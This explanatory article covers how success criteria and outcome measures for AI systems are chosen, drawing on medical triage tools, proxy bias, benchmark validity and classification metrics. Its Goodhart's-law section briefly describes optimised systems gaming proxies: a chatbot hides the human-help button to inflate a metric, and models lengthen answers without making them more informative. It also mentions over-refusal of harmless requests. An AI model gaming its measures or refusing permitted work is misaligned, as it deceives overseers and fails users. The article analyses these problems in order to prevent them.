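# Can success criteria for AI systems be set in advance, and how are outcome measures chosen?

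## What does it mean for an AI system to succeed?

A success criterion for an AI system states what the system should achieve, how to measure it, and what result is good enough. Developers use these criteria to decide whether a system is ready for release, buyers to choose between products, and regulators and public services to decide what to permit or pay for. Some people think the criteria should be written down before anyone sees results, while others reply that nobody knows what to require of a system until they have watched it work.

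Suppose 10,000 people send photographs of their moles to a tool that decides who needs to see a dermatologist, and 100 of them have melanoma, the deadliest form of skin cancer. If the tool calls every mole harmless, it is right about 9,900 people and therefore 99% accurate, but it misses every cancer. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, begin with a real claim of 99.8% accuracy for a skin-cancer app, and point out that a tool that never reported melanoma could score about as well in the general population. An accuracy figure can be correct and still be a poor measure of whether a tool does what people wanted it for.

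England's National Health Service (NHS) uses a tool of this kind called Deep Ensemble for Recognition of Malignancy (DERM), made by the company Skin Analytics. When a family doctor urgently refers a patient with a suspicious mole, clinic staff photograph it through a magnifying lens on a smartphone, and DERM assigns it to one of seven categories. Patients whose moles are classed as benign can leave the urgent pathway without seeing a dermatologist, while a dermatologist reviews any case classed as cancer or pre-cancer. Some hospitals add a "second read", in which a clinician checks DERM's result before anyone goes home. In May 2025 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on treatments and devices, allowed hospitals to use DERM for three years while the company gathers more evidence, on terms set out in *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies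 for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025).

### From goal to decision

Judging whether such a tool succeeds takes a series of choices, starting with its goal. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* gives the goal as more capacity and faster diagnosis. In 2023/24, more than 650,000 people entered the urgent pathway, and 120,000 of them had no answer within the standard 28 days. According to NICE, only 6% of urgent referrals turn out to be skin cancer. A tool that called every lesion harmless would therefore be about 94% accurate on these referrals and would clear the queue, while missing every cancer. The goal therefore needs to be "free up dermatologists without missing cancers", not just "free up dermatologists".

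The *construct* is the thing one wants to know about but cannot measure directly. Here there are at least two, the capacity of a dermatology service and the presence of a dangerous cancer. Even a biopsy does not always settle whether a dangerous cancer is present, because pathologists disagree about what they see. *Overdiagnosis of Melanoma In Situ* (Greco, Di Guardo and colleagues, 2026) describes a German study in which all eight experts agreed on only 53.5% of 792 suspicious lesions. Teams often measure a *proxy* instead, something easier to measure that stands in for the construct.

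An *outcome* is a change in the world that the system's makers want it to bring about or avoid, such as shorter waits or fewer deaths from melanoma. An *outcome measure* specifies how to record that change, including what to count, in whom and when. For example, if the outcome is faster diagnosis, the measure could be the share of urgently referred adults who have cancer diagnosed or ruled out within 28 days of referral. In *Goals and Success Measures for AI-Enabled Systems*, a set of lecture slides for software engineers, Kang says a measure should ideally be precise enough that an independent party could set up the measurement without the original team's help.

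A *metric* is a number computed from the system's outputs or effects, such as accuracy. Sensitivity, which computer scientists call recall, is the share of cancers that the tool flags, and specificity is the share of harmless moles that it correctly lets go. A tool that calls every mole harmless scores zero on sensitivity and 100% on specificity. Choosing among these metrics involves a judgement about harm, since accuracy, as Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues observe, gives a missed melanoma and a false alarm the same weight.

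A *pass mark* is the value at or beyond which a system counts as good enough. *A normative framework for artificial intelligence as a sociotechnical system in healthcare* (McCradden, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of IDx-DR, a tool that screens for diabetic eye disease, whose investigators set minimum values for sensitivity and specificity in advance. A regulator or buyer applies a pass mark to the tool itself. It is easy to confuse with a *referral threshold*, the predicted risk above which a tool used in a clinic flags a patient for action.

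The last step is deciding whether to release, buy, restrict or withdraw the system. This decision does not have to follow automatically from a score. NICE let hospitals use DERM although it said that the system's effect on capacity, the main reason for wanting it, was still unclear. NICE also set conditions, including a second read for every patient with black or brown skin.

### Four levels at which a system can succeed

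People may mean different things when they call a system successful. Kang's slides divide success into layers, from the model's properties up to the objectives of the organisation that runs it. Fryback and Thornbury published a finer scale for radiology in 1991, and Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025) adapted it to AI products in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*. For most purposes, four levels are enough.

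| Level | What a claim of success means | What one might measure for a skin-cancer triage tool | Steps on Fryback and Thornbury's scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | The model gives the right answers | Sensitivity, specificity | 1–2 |
| Work | People using the model decide better or faster | Diagnoses with and without the tool, dermatologists' hours, biopsies ordered | 3–4 |
| People served | Patients, pupils or customers are better off | Time to diagnosis, illness, deaths | 5 |
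| Organisation or society | The benefit justifies what everyone pays for it | Cost per cancer found, waiting times across the whole service | 6 |

Evidence is scarcer towards the bottom of the table. Antonissen and colleagues looked for peer-reviewed papers on 173 radiology products certified for sale in Europe. As of March 2023, 66% had at least one paper, but only 31% had any evidence beyond feasibility and the model's stand-alone accuracy. The missing evidence matters because success at one level does not guarantee success at the next. *Beyond Accuracy*, a review of diagnostic tests, reports that Fryback and Thornbury considered each level necessary but none sufficient. A tool can meet a necessary level without an outstanding score. For example, one that only sorts a queue may do its job with a lower score than the specialist at the end of it.

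Skin-cancer tools do well when judged on their outputs. *Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics* (Laiouar-Pedari, Kühn and colleagues, 2026) pooled 11 studies with more than 2,500 participants and found AI and dermatologists comparable at diagnosing melanoma, although many of the studies had a high risk of bias. NICE's committee saw no evidence that DERM was less sensitive than a dermatologist.

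The effect on dermatologists' work is harder to establish. At two NHS trusts (the organisations that run hospitals), second readers overturned 40% to 50% of the discharges that DERM proposed. They may have been too cautious, but a discharge that a clinician reverses saves no time, even if DERM was right to propose it.

*Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* (Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) reports on the first 1,230 lesions that DERM assessed at one trust in north-west England. Among lesions that were biopsied, DERM's sensitivity was 95.3%, against 88.5% for dermatologists. This comparison disadvantages the dermatologists, because they were suspicious enough to order the biopsies and were counted as missing a cancer only because it was not their leading diagnosis. Dermatologists were better at identifying the exact diagnosis, getting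 it right 61.6% of the time against DERM's 28.6%. A triage tool can misdiagnose a lesion and still succeed if it sends the patient to the right place, but the dermatologist also sees DERM's diagnosis and may rely on it.

In the same study, 274 lesions (22.3%) left the pathway before the patient saw a dermatologist in person. The trust had a human check every discharge that DERM proposed, so the work of remote review partly offset the savings in appointments. The checks also led to the diagnosis of four cancers that DERM had classified as benign. Dropping the checks would have saved more work but missed those four cancers, improving results at one level and worsening them at another.

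Even if DERM does save dermatologists' time, patients may not benefit. Clinical experts told NICE that some people on the urgent pathway have painful inflammatory conditions, which a dermatologist would diagnose at the first appointment. If DERM correctly reports that they have no cancer, they may instead join the slower queue.

An AI system can succeed by one measure and fail by another, as a skin cancer app did in the Netherlands. In 2019 a Dutch health insurer offered 2.2 million adults free use of SkinVision, an app that rates photographs of skin lesions as low or high risk. In *An artificial intelligence based app for skin cancer detection*, Smak Gregoor, Sangers and colleagues (2023) matched 18,960 users with 56,880 people who had not used the app and compared their insurance claims over a year. Users had more claims for cancers and pre-cancers (6.0% against 4.6%), but also far more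 for harmless lesions (5.9% against 1.7%). Each additional cancer or pre-cancer cost €2,567 to find and treat. According to *AI-based skin cancer detection*, a commentary on the study, the app performed as its developers had reported. Smak Gregoor and colleagues estimated that even an app that never erred would cost €1,119 per additional cancer or pre-cancer found. The study was observational, and people who worry about their skin are more likely to download such an app, so some of the extra claims of both kinds probably reflect the users rather than the software.

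Those additional finds may not have helped the users, because finding more melanoma does not necessarily reduce deaths from it. Greco and colleagues review Danish records in which diagnoses of melanoma in situ, the earliest stage, rose by 476% in men and 357% in women between 1999 and 2019, while deaths from melanoma stayed level. Deaths could also have stayed level because melanoma was becoming more common and early surgery was preventing deaths. However, biopsies rose in step with diagnoses, which suggests that much of the increase came from more testing. A triage tool judged by the number of melanomas it finds could therefore improve every year on that measure without helping anyone live longer.

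### Before and after the results

An *ex ante* (Latin for "from before") criterion is a standard of success that someone writes down before the results it will judge are known. A *post hoc* ("after this") criterion is one that someone adopts or changes after the results are known. If a company ran a trial to see whether its tool reduced missed cancers, found no reduction, and then announced that the tool had succeeded because it shortened waiting times, that criterion would be post hoc, even if waiting times had shortened.

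Criteria are set in advance if they are chosen before the results they apply to are known, even if the system is already in use. NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* (2025) lists what the company must show about DERM by the end of the three years. NHS services had been using DERM since 2020, and NICE had already seen figures drawn from 85,955 lesions. That experience informed the plan, but its criteria were still set before the new data came in.

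Asking whether success criteria can be set in advance raises three separate questions, which DERM and the Dutch app help to distinguish. The first is whether anyone can write such criteria in advance at all, and NICE's example shows that they can. Its plan names biopsies, face-to-face appointments, time to diagnosis or discharge, costs, and accuracy in people with black or brown skin. The plan sets these outcome measures without specifying how much improvement would count as success. For example, it does not say how many fewer appointments would be enough.

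The Dutch app gives reason to doubt that criteria set in advance can cover everything that will turn out to matter. A careful planner would have thought to count the harmless moles that the app wrongly flagged. But Smak Gregoor and colleagues found that users whom the app had only ever rated low risk also had about twice the odds of a claim for a harmless lesion, a result they thought curious. A count of false alarms would have missed these users because the app never flagged their moles.

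Organizations that set success criteria in advance can later change them, as NICE did with its plan for DERM. Under the plan, NICE's committee could not recommend routine use without the evidence listed as essential. That list at first included a comparison of accuracy between DERM and teledermatology (dermatologists judging photographs remotely). In March 2026, ten months into the three-year period, NICE moved the comparison to a list of evidence that would support a decision but was not essential. It recorded the change without giving a reason, though the revised plan rates the existing evidence on that comparison as good but indirect, which may explain it. NICE also added costs and time to diagnosis to the essential list. Whether these changes were reasonable depends on how binding the first version should have been.

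Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. A team can hold itself to a list of criteria it knows is incomplete, or draw up a thorough list that nobody enforces. If users always discover new faults after release, that is a reason to doubt that any list is complete. It does not follow that writing down the known faults was a waste of time, or that the developer may ignore them once the scores come in.

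## How does a goal become something that can be measured?

A team cannot set a pass mark for "a promising customer" or "a patient who needs extra help" until it has decided what to measure. Data scientists use the term *problem formulation* for turning a vague aim like these into a *target variable*, the quantity a model learns to predict. The target is usually a proxy for what the team cares about, and the choice often depends on what data already exists.

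Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, describe how a US company they call CarCorp tried to turn a business goal into something a model could predict. One of them spent six months as a data scientist at CarCorp's parent company, whose data science team worked on the project. CarCorp sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted a car loan, and its managers wanted to improve the "quality" of these leads. They first defined a good lead as a person whom a particular dealer would finance, so the model would have to match each person with the dealer most likely to lend. But few dealers told CarCorp whom they had approved. The company had rough credit scores for about 10% of its leads, and market research suggested that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances of getting a loan. So a good lead came to mean a person with a score above 500.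 This was also too hard to predict, because many of the scores were given only as a range, 476 to 525, which included the cut-off. The best model did little better than chance, and the company halted the project.

Borrowers would have fared differently under the two targets. With matching, someone who scored 480 might still have reached a dealer willing to lend to them, but with the cut-off, no dealer might ever have seen their details. Passi and Barocas do not conclude that matching was fairer, since it would also have reproduced any prejudice in the dealers' past decisions. The team chose between the targets based on the data it had.

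CarCorp was not unusual in this. For *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 data scientists in health care and education, who often built their targets from whatever data they had. One wanted to predict complications of diabetes and started with heart disease, but switched to kidney function because heart disease was hard to predict. Several had firm minimum standards for predictive performance but were flexible about whether the target measured the right thing. Guerdan and colleagues suggest this is because performance comes as a single number, while judging validity means weighing several kinds of evidence.

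Revising a target against the data can also produce a better one than fixing it at the start. Another interviewee needed rules for identifying animals with a given disease from their records, but vets could not supply a precise definition. They revised the rules together 20 to 30 times, checking each version against the clinical notes of the animals it had misclassified.

### When cost stands in for illness

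US health systems run care-management programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals want to offer them to the patients who would benefit most. Identifying those patients would require knowing how each one would fare with and without the programme. Hospitals instead assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, and software developers commonly estimate need by predicting how much each patient's care will cost.

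*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of these tools. By industry estimates, such tools were applied to about 200 million people in the United States each year. The researchers studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The tool used a year of each patient's insurance claims, but not race, to predict the patient's total medical spending in the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

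At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. A count of diagnoses depends partly on who gets to see a doctor, but blood pressure readings and laboratory results also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the cutoff were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients above the 97th percentile from 17.7% to 46.5%.

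The tool showed little racial bias in predicting cost. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5%, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. The tool failed as a measure of illness because Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other obstacles to care, including transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and the way some doctors treat Black patients. A more accurate forecast of cost would not have helped, because it would have reproduced the spending gap more closely.

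The researchers next trained three models of their own, which differed only in what they predicted: total cost, "avoidable" cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), or the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. The table describes the roughly 3% of patients each model rated highest in data held back from training.

| What the model predicted | Share of all costs in this group | Share of all avoidable costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in this group |
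|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own target, but none did badly on the others. Patients selected by the model that predicted illness accounted for almost as much of the avoidable cost as those selected by the model that predicted total cost, and the proportion who were Black nearly doubled, to 26.7%. Their share of total costs was lower, at 12.1% rather than 16.5%, which would matter to an insurer that mainly wanted to find expensive patients. The proportion of Black patients was also well short of the 46.5% in the simulation, perhaps partly because the simulation used the illnesses patients actually had, while the model had to predict them.

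Doctors, who made many of the enrolment decisions, did little to correct the tool. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

When the researchers contacted the tool's manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. A new target combining health with cost cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The manufacturer could therefore largely correct the ranking, but this does not show that the change made any patient healthier.

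Cost was a defensible choice, because insurance records measure it well and the programme existed partly to save money. The Society of Actuaries also graded ten widely used tools, including this one, on how well they predicted cost. A tool could therefore do well in the industry's own evaluation without anyone checking whether it found the sickest patients.

### Testing whether a measure fits

*Construct validity* is the degree to which evidence supports the claim that a measure captures the construct it is meant to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for things like personality, which nobody can observe directly. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applies it to computer systems and describes several tests, four of which are especially useful here.

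- **Content validity:** does the measure cover what matters about the construct, and leave out what does not? Cost fails this test before anyone opens a spreadsheet, because spending depends on access to care as well as on health.
- **Convergent validity:** does the measure agree with other measures of the same construct that have already been through validity tests of their own? Agreement between two tools that both predict cost would prove little.
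- **Predictive validity:** does the measure predict related things that nobody used to build it? An ordinary accuracy check only asks whether a model predicts its own target in new data. The care-management tool passed that check, but patients with equal scores did not turn out to be equally healthy.
- **Consequential validity:** what happens when people act on the measure? In this case, healthier White patients got places ahead of sicker Black patients.

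Jacobs and Wallach regard validity as a matter of degree, so these tests inform a judgement and do not produce a certificate.

Other medical tools have similar faults. *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms* (Coots, Linn and colleagues, 2024) discusses the Framingham Risk Score, which doctors used to help decide who should take statins. The score predicted coronary heart disease but not heart failure, which was more common among Black people, so it could understate their overall risk. Coots and colleagues also warn against training a diabetes model on whether a doctor has ever diagnosed the disease. Such a model would predict who gets diagnosed, and so underestimate risk in groups with less access to care. Including blood test results in the target avoids much of this problem.

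Criminal justice has no direct test for whether someone has reoffended. US courts use a tool called COMPAS to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend, and its documentation defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. But police sometimes arrest innocent people, and many offences never lead to an arrest. Suppose that 20% of defendants in each of two districts reoffend within two years, and that police arrest half of the reoffenders in the first district but only a quarter in the second. If we ignore false arrests, the re-arrest rates will be 10% and 5%. A model that predicts arrests perfectly will rate defendants in the first district as twice as risky on average, although they are no more likely to reoffend.

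Testing the model on new data will not reveal the mistake, because the new data record arrests too. Passi and Barocas point out that when the training and test data contain the same errors, there is no way to know when the model is wrong. They describe arrests as a racially biased record of crime, so the errors would fall more heavily on some groups than on others. Comparing COMPAS with similar tools would not reveal the mistake either. Jacobs and Wallach warn that its scores would probably agree with those of other tools that rely on arrests, which could create a false sense of security. Obermeyer and colleagues could expose the problem with using cost as a measure because the hospital also held records of illness, but nobody holds a full record of offences.

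### Do AI benchmarks measure what their names suggest?

Developers compare AI models on *benchmarks*, sets of tasks with a scoring rule and usually a name such as "reasoning" or "safety". For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% defined what they were meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, so only about two in five benchmarks had a widely agreed definition. Of the benchmark articles, 53.4% offered evidence of construct validity, meaning that the benchmark measures what it is meant to measure, and only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results.

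*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) concludes from this kind of evidence that many benchmarks are largely useless. The figures don't support a conclusion that strong, because they show only how often authors reported evidence of validity. A benchmark can measure the right thing even if its authors never demonstrated that it does.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 56 benchmarks by running 53 models on them. They discarded eight benchmarks that had technical problems or no longer separated the models, then compared how the rest ranked the models. Benchmarks that measure the same thing should produce more similar rankings than benchmarks that measure different things. However, reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as closely as they did with other reasoning benchmarks. Benchmarks labelled as measuring bias, or refusal of harmful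 requests, often agreed only weakly with others that had the same label. Whether two benchmarks were scored by the same AI judge predicted their agreement better than whether they covered the same subject.

BBQ, a widely used test of bias, may also measure how well a model reasons. A typical question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and asks who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might pick John because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy tracked scores on reasoning benchmarks more closely than it tracked scores on other bias benchmarks. A better BBQ score may therefore show only that a new model reasons better, yet it is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model.

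These correlations can mislead. Two sound tests of bias could disagree, because bias may be several different things. Tests of reasoning and knowledge will agree, even if the two skills are distinct, if one general ability drives most scores, and Desai and colleagues did not correct for this. The method can also support a benchmark. Tests of "over-refusal", which researchers created to catch models that turn down harmless requests, did measure something different from the general tests they were compared with.

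### When a measure becomes a target

A measure that works well may stop working when it becomes a target. This is what people now usually mean by *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down when someone uses them for control.

Suppose a company wants a chatbot that solves customers' problems. The company cannot easily tell whether a problem has been solved, so it counts the chats that end without staff stepping in. That count includes chats where the customer gave up. Here are four versions of the chatbot, each tried on 100 customers.

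| Version | Problems solved | Customers who gave up | Chats that ended without staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| B | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| C | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| D | 45 | 45 | 90 |

The measure ranks the first three versions of the chatbot in the correct order. The company then tries hundreds of variations and keeps the one that ends the most chats without staff. This is version D, which hides the button for reaching a person. The measure rises from 70 to 90, but the number of problems solved falls from 60 to 45.

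The measure equals the goal plus a discrepancy, in this case the customers who gave up. As long as the discrepancy stayed at 10, the company could raise the measure only by solving more problems. Once it searched widely enough, it found that making customers give up was an easier way to raise the measure. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes the general pattern, in which selecting harder on a proxy increasingly favors models with a large discrepancy.

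The damage this does depends on how large the discrepancy can become. If quality and measurement error are independent and follow the same bell curve, half of a system's lead on the measure is real on average, so a system that scores four points above average is about two points better than average. Choosing the top scorer still helps, though less than its score suggests. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that when extreme errors are more common than extreme quality, a higher score among the top scorers can go with a worse result. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) describes a harmless version, in which the measure becomes less informative near the top but selecting on it still achieves the goal.

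A measure can also fail because it is correlated with quality but does not cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers may tend to be both longer and better, but a system can learn to write longer answers without making them more informative.

People can also game a measure. Many US school districts have judged teachers by scores calculated from their pupils' test results, and some have used the scores to decide who keeps their job. According to Jacobs and Wallach, schools responded by manipulating their scores, and teachers by teaching to the test.

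The care-management tool went wrong without this pressure, because cost already understated the needs of Black patients before anyone tried to influence it. A comparison using old records could therefore expose the problem.

### What can a team find out before release?

A team can examine content validity without data by asking what else would make the number go up or down. It can test convergent and predictive validity on past data if it has a second, independent measure of the construct. Obermeyer and colleagues used existing hospital records to compare illness between Black and White patients with equal scores, and the manufacturer repeated their analysis on its own national data. The manufacturer could probably have made this comparison before selling the tool, if someone had thought of it.

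These checks can reveal a poor proxy, but they cannot show that acting on a good one will help. Even a perfect ranking of patients by illness would not show whether the sickest benefit most from extra nursing. To find that out, researchers would have to compare patients who enter the programme with similar patients who do not. Surrogate outcomes in medicine have a similar limitation.

It is also hard to predict from past data how people will behave once the measure affects them. Guerdan and colleagues interviewed a data scientist who had built a tool that graded school essays from one to six. The data scientist's team tuned the tool to the most prominent metric in the research literature, and it almost never gave a six. Anyone could have spotted that before release by counting the grades. It would have been harder to foresee that some students would rewrite an essay as many as 60 times to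 try to get a perfect score.

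## How are metrics and pass marks chosen?

Once a team has decided what to measure, it has to choose how to score its system and what score counts as a pass. Two sensible metrics can rank the same pair of systems in opposite orders, so the choice of metric may decide which system is judged better.

Suppose a health service is choosing between two tools for checking moles and tests both on 10,000 people with one mole each. As in the earlier example, 100 of these people have melanoma. Tool A catches 95 of the melanomas but also flags 1,980 harmless moles. Tool B catches 80 melanomas and flags 495 harmless moles.

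| | Tool A | Tool B | Flagging nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanomas flagged (true positives, TP) | 95 | 80 | 0 |
| Melanomas missed (false negatives, FN) | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless moles flagged (false positives, FP) | 1,980 | 495 | 0 |
| Harmless moles let go (true negatives, TN) | 7,920 | 9,405 | 9,900 |

### What each metric leaves out

Five common metrics come straight from these counts.

| Metric | Formula | Tool A | Tool B | What it ignores |
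|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / everyone | 80.15% | 94.85% | Whether an error is a missed cancer or a false alarm |
| Recall (sensitivity) | TP / (TP + FN) | 95% | 80% | False alarms |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | 80% | 95% | Missed cancers |
| Precision (positive predictive value) | TP / (TP + FP) | 4.6% | 13.9% | Missed cancers |
| F1 score | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.09 | 0.24 | Harmless moles correctly let go |

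B is much more accurate than A, but a tool that flagged nobody would be more accurate than either, at 99%. A has the higher recall, though flagging all 10,000 people would give a recall of 100%. Reporting recall and specificity together shows that both of these extreme tools are useless, but not whether A or B is better, because A has higher recall and B has higher specificity.

Someone with a flagged mole will care more about precision, which is the chance that the flag is right. That chance is about 1 in 22 with A and 1 in 7 with B. Precision depends on both the tool and how common the disease is. If 6% of the people had cancer, as among urgent NHS referrals, and recall and specificity stayed the same, A's precision would rise from 4.6% to 23%.

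The matching figure for people the tool clears is *negative predictive value*, the share of them who don't have cancer. When cancer is rare, almost any tool scores well on it. Tool B scores 99.8% (9,405 out of 9,425) although it misses a fifth of the melanomas, and a tool that flagged nobody would score 99%. Health Tech Digital, a trade publication, reports that DERM's negative predictive value for melanoma is also 99.8%, compared with 98.9% for dermatologists who see patients in person. That comparison is fair only if both groups of patients were equally likely to have melanoma.

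The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays low if either of them is low. The F-beta score is a more general version with a setting, beta, that gives recall more weight as it rises. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn that the effect of beta is not linear, so a team that knows how much more it cares about recall may still not know what value to choose. With a beta of 2, B still scores 0.41 to A's 0.19. A overtakes B only when beta passes about 8.6, and few dermatologists could say whether that value matches their priorities.

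Many tools produce a risk between 0 and 100% instead of a yes or no. The *area under the ROC curve* (AUROC) summarises how well such a tool ranks people. The curve plots recall against the share of healthy people flagged, at every referral threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen person with melanoma gets a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen person without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC doesn't depend on which threshold the clinic uses. A and B could be the same model at two different thresholds, and they would then have the same AUROC. AUROC also doesn't depend on the size of the predicted risks, only on their order. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, point out that dividing every risk by 100 would leave AUROC unchanged, even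 though doctors would then send almost nobody for treatment.

*Calibration* is how closely predicted risks match observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 5 in every 100 people to whom it assigns a 5% risk will have the disease. The usual check is a calibration plot, which shows the observed frequency at each level of predicted risk. But calibration doesn't measure how well a model separates people who have the disease from people who don't. If 100 of 10,000 people have the disease, a model that gives everyone a 1% risk is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help identify those 100.

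### Weighing false alarms against missed cancers

Tool A finds 15 more melanomas than Tool B but raises 1,485 more false alarms, or 99 for each extra melanoma. To choose between them, the health service has to decide whether finding one more melanoma is worth that many false alarms.

*Net benefit* puts true and false positives on one scale:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

Here n is the number of people assessed and p is the referral threshold. Someone who would refer a patient at a 1% risk, but no lower, is willing to refer 99 people without cancer to refer one who has it. They consider a false positive to do 1/99 as much harm as a true positive does good, and 1/99 is the value of p/(1 − p) when p is 1%. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) compares this weight to the exchange rate a wine importer needs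 to subtract costs in euros from income in dollars.

The next table multiplies net benefit by 10,000. A score of 75 is as good as finding 75 melanomas with no false alarms, and flagging nobody always scores zero.

| Referral threshold (p) | False alarms accepted per melanoma | Tool A | Tool B | Flagging everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 199 | 85.1 | 77.5 | 50.3 |
| 1% | 99 | 75.0 | 75.0 | 0 |
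| 2% | 49 | 54.6 | 69.9 | −102.0 |

The tools tie at a threshold of 1%, while A does better at 0.5% and B does better at 2%. Because A and B answer only yes or no, their counts stay the same in every row. If they gave risk estimates instead, moving the threshold would also change whom they flag.

Thresholds this low are realistic for skin cancer. Vickers and colleagues consider a threshold under 2 or 3% plausible for a skin biopsy but doubtful for a prostate biopsy, which is painful and can cause sepsis. English guidance on suspected cancer of all kinds uses a threshold of 3%, which means accepting about 32 false alarms per cancer. At that threshold, B would come out ahead by 65 to 34. Few thresholds in the previous guidance were below 5%, but NICE's guideline group wanted a lower figure so that doctors would diagnose more cancers. It agreed on 3% after considering the clinical and financial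 costs. In its *Appendix B stakeholder consultation comments table*, NICE later defended the figure as pragmatic and based on consensus. Nobody could have calculated it from data alone, and who should set such a rate is partly an ethical question.

Some metrics implicitly set an exchange rate between missed cases and false alarms. *Balanced accuracy*, the average of recall and specificity, is 87.5% for both A and B. It always weighs errors as if the referral threshold equalled the share of people who have the disease. That share is 1% here, so the tools tie on balanced accuracy, just as they tie on net benefit at a 1% threshold. If melanoma were ten times as common, balanced accuracy would count one missed melanoma as equal to 9 false alarms instead of 99, even though the harm from a missed melanoma or an unnecessary biopsy would be the same.

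People who disagree about the exchange rate may still agree on which tool to use. Researchers can plot net benefit over a range of thresholds, called a *decision curve*, and see whether one option has the highest net benefit throughout. If every dermatologist's threshold lay between 2% and 4%, B would be the better choice whichever of them was right. Researchers can also set the range in advance as a criterion. For instance, *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* describes a model for reading cell samples. Its developers plotted the curve from 5% to 95% but had committed beforehand to interpreting only the part from 5% to 30%.

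Net benefit has limits too. It counts every melanoma equally, including those that would never have harmed anyone, and treats the two-thousandth false alarm as no worse than the first. A clinic with 600 free appointments could see all 575 people B flags but not all of the 2,075 people A flags, whatever exchange rate its doctors preferred.

### Which measures should a team report?

Studies often report little about how well an AI system performs. Of 59 studies of AI in primary care that reported any performance figures, 46 gave only one measure, according to *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Community-Based Primary Health Care*, a 2021 review.

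*Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (Van Calster and colleagues, *The Lancet Digital Health*, 2025) assesses 32 measures for medical models that predict a yes-or-no outcome. It was written as guidance for STRATOS, an international initiative on statistical methods. It says a measure should be *proper*, meaning that a model with the wrong probabilities cannot, on average, score better than one with the right probabilities. A measure should also either assess only statistical performance or explicitly weigh the consequences of errors. Seventeen measures meet both conditions, and only F1 meets neither. Accuracy, recall, specificity and precision are all improper at the thresholds doctors normally use.

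Their worked example shows why properness matters. The ADNEX model estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant, which helps surgeons decide how extensively to operate. The researchers used data on 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour. ADNEX ranked the women well, with an AUROC of 0.91, but its risk estimates were too low, and 23% more women had cancer than it predicted. Yet correcting the estimates lowered accuracy at a 10% threshold from 79% to 69% and F1 from 0.82 to 0.76.

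These metrics got worse even though the model had improved. The correction raised the predicted risks, so more women crossed the 10% threshold. By the reported percentages, this added 13 true positives and 105 false positives, or about eight false alarms for each extra cancer found. At a 10% threshold, up to nine are acceptable, so net benefit rose slightly, from 0.443 to 0.444. Accuracy fell because it counts a false alarm as heavily as a missed cancer. A team that had promised in advance to keep accuracy above 75% would have had to reject the correction.

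Van Calster and colleagues ask every team to report AUROC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical usefulness such as net benefit with its decision curve, and a plot of the predicted risks for people with and without the disease. They accept recall and specificity as descriptive measures if a team reports both. They also say that no AUROC value is high enough to show that a model is useful.

Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) argue that good ranking and good calibration also do not guarantee that a model is safe to use. Suppose a model predicts that certain patients will die soon even with treatment, so doctors stop treating them. The patients die and the model looks accurate, although some of them might have lived with treatment. Detecting this harm requires studying what happens to patients when doctors use the model.

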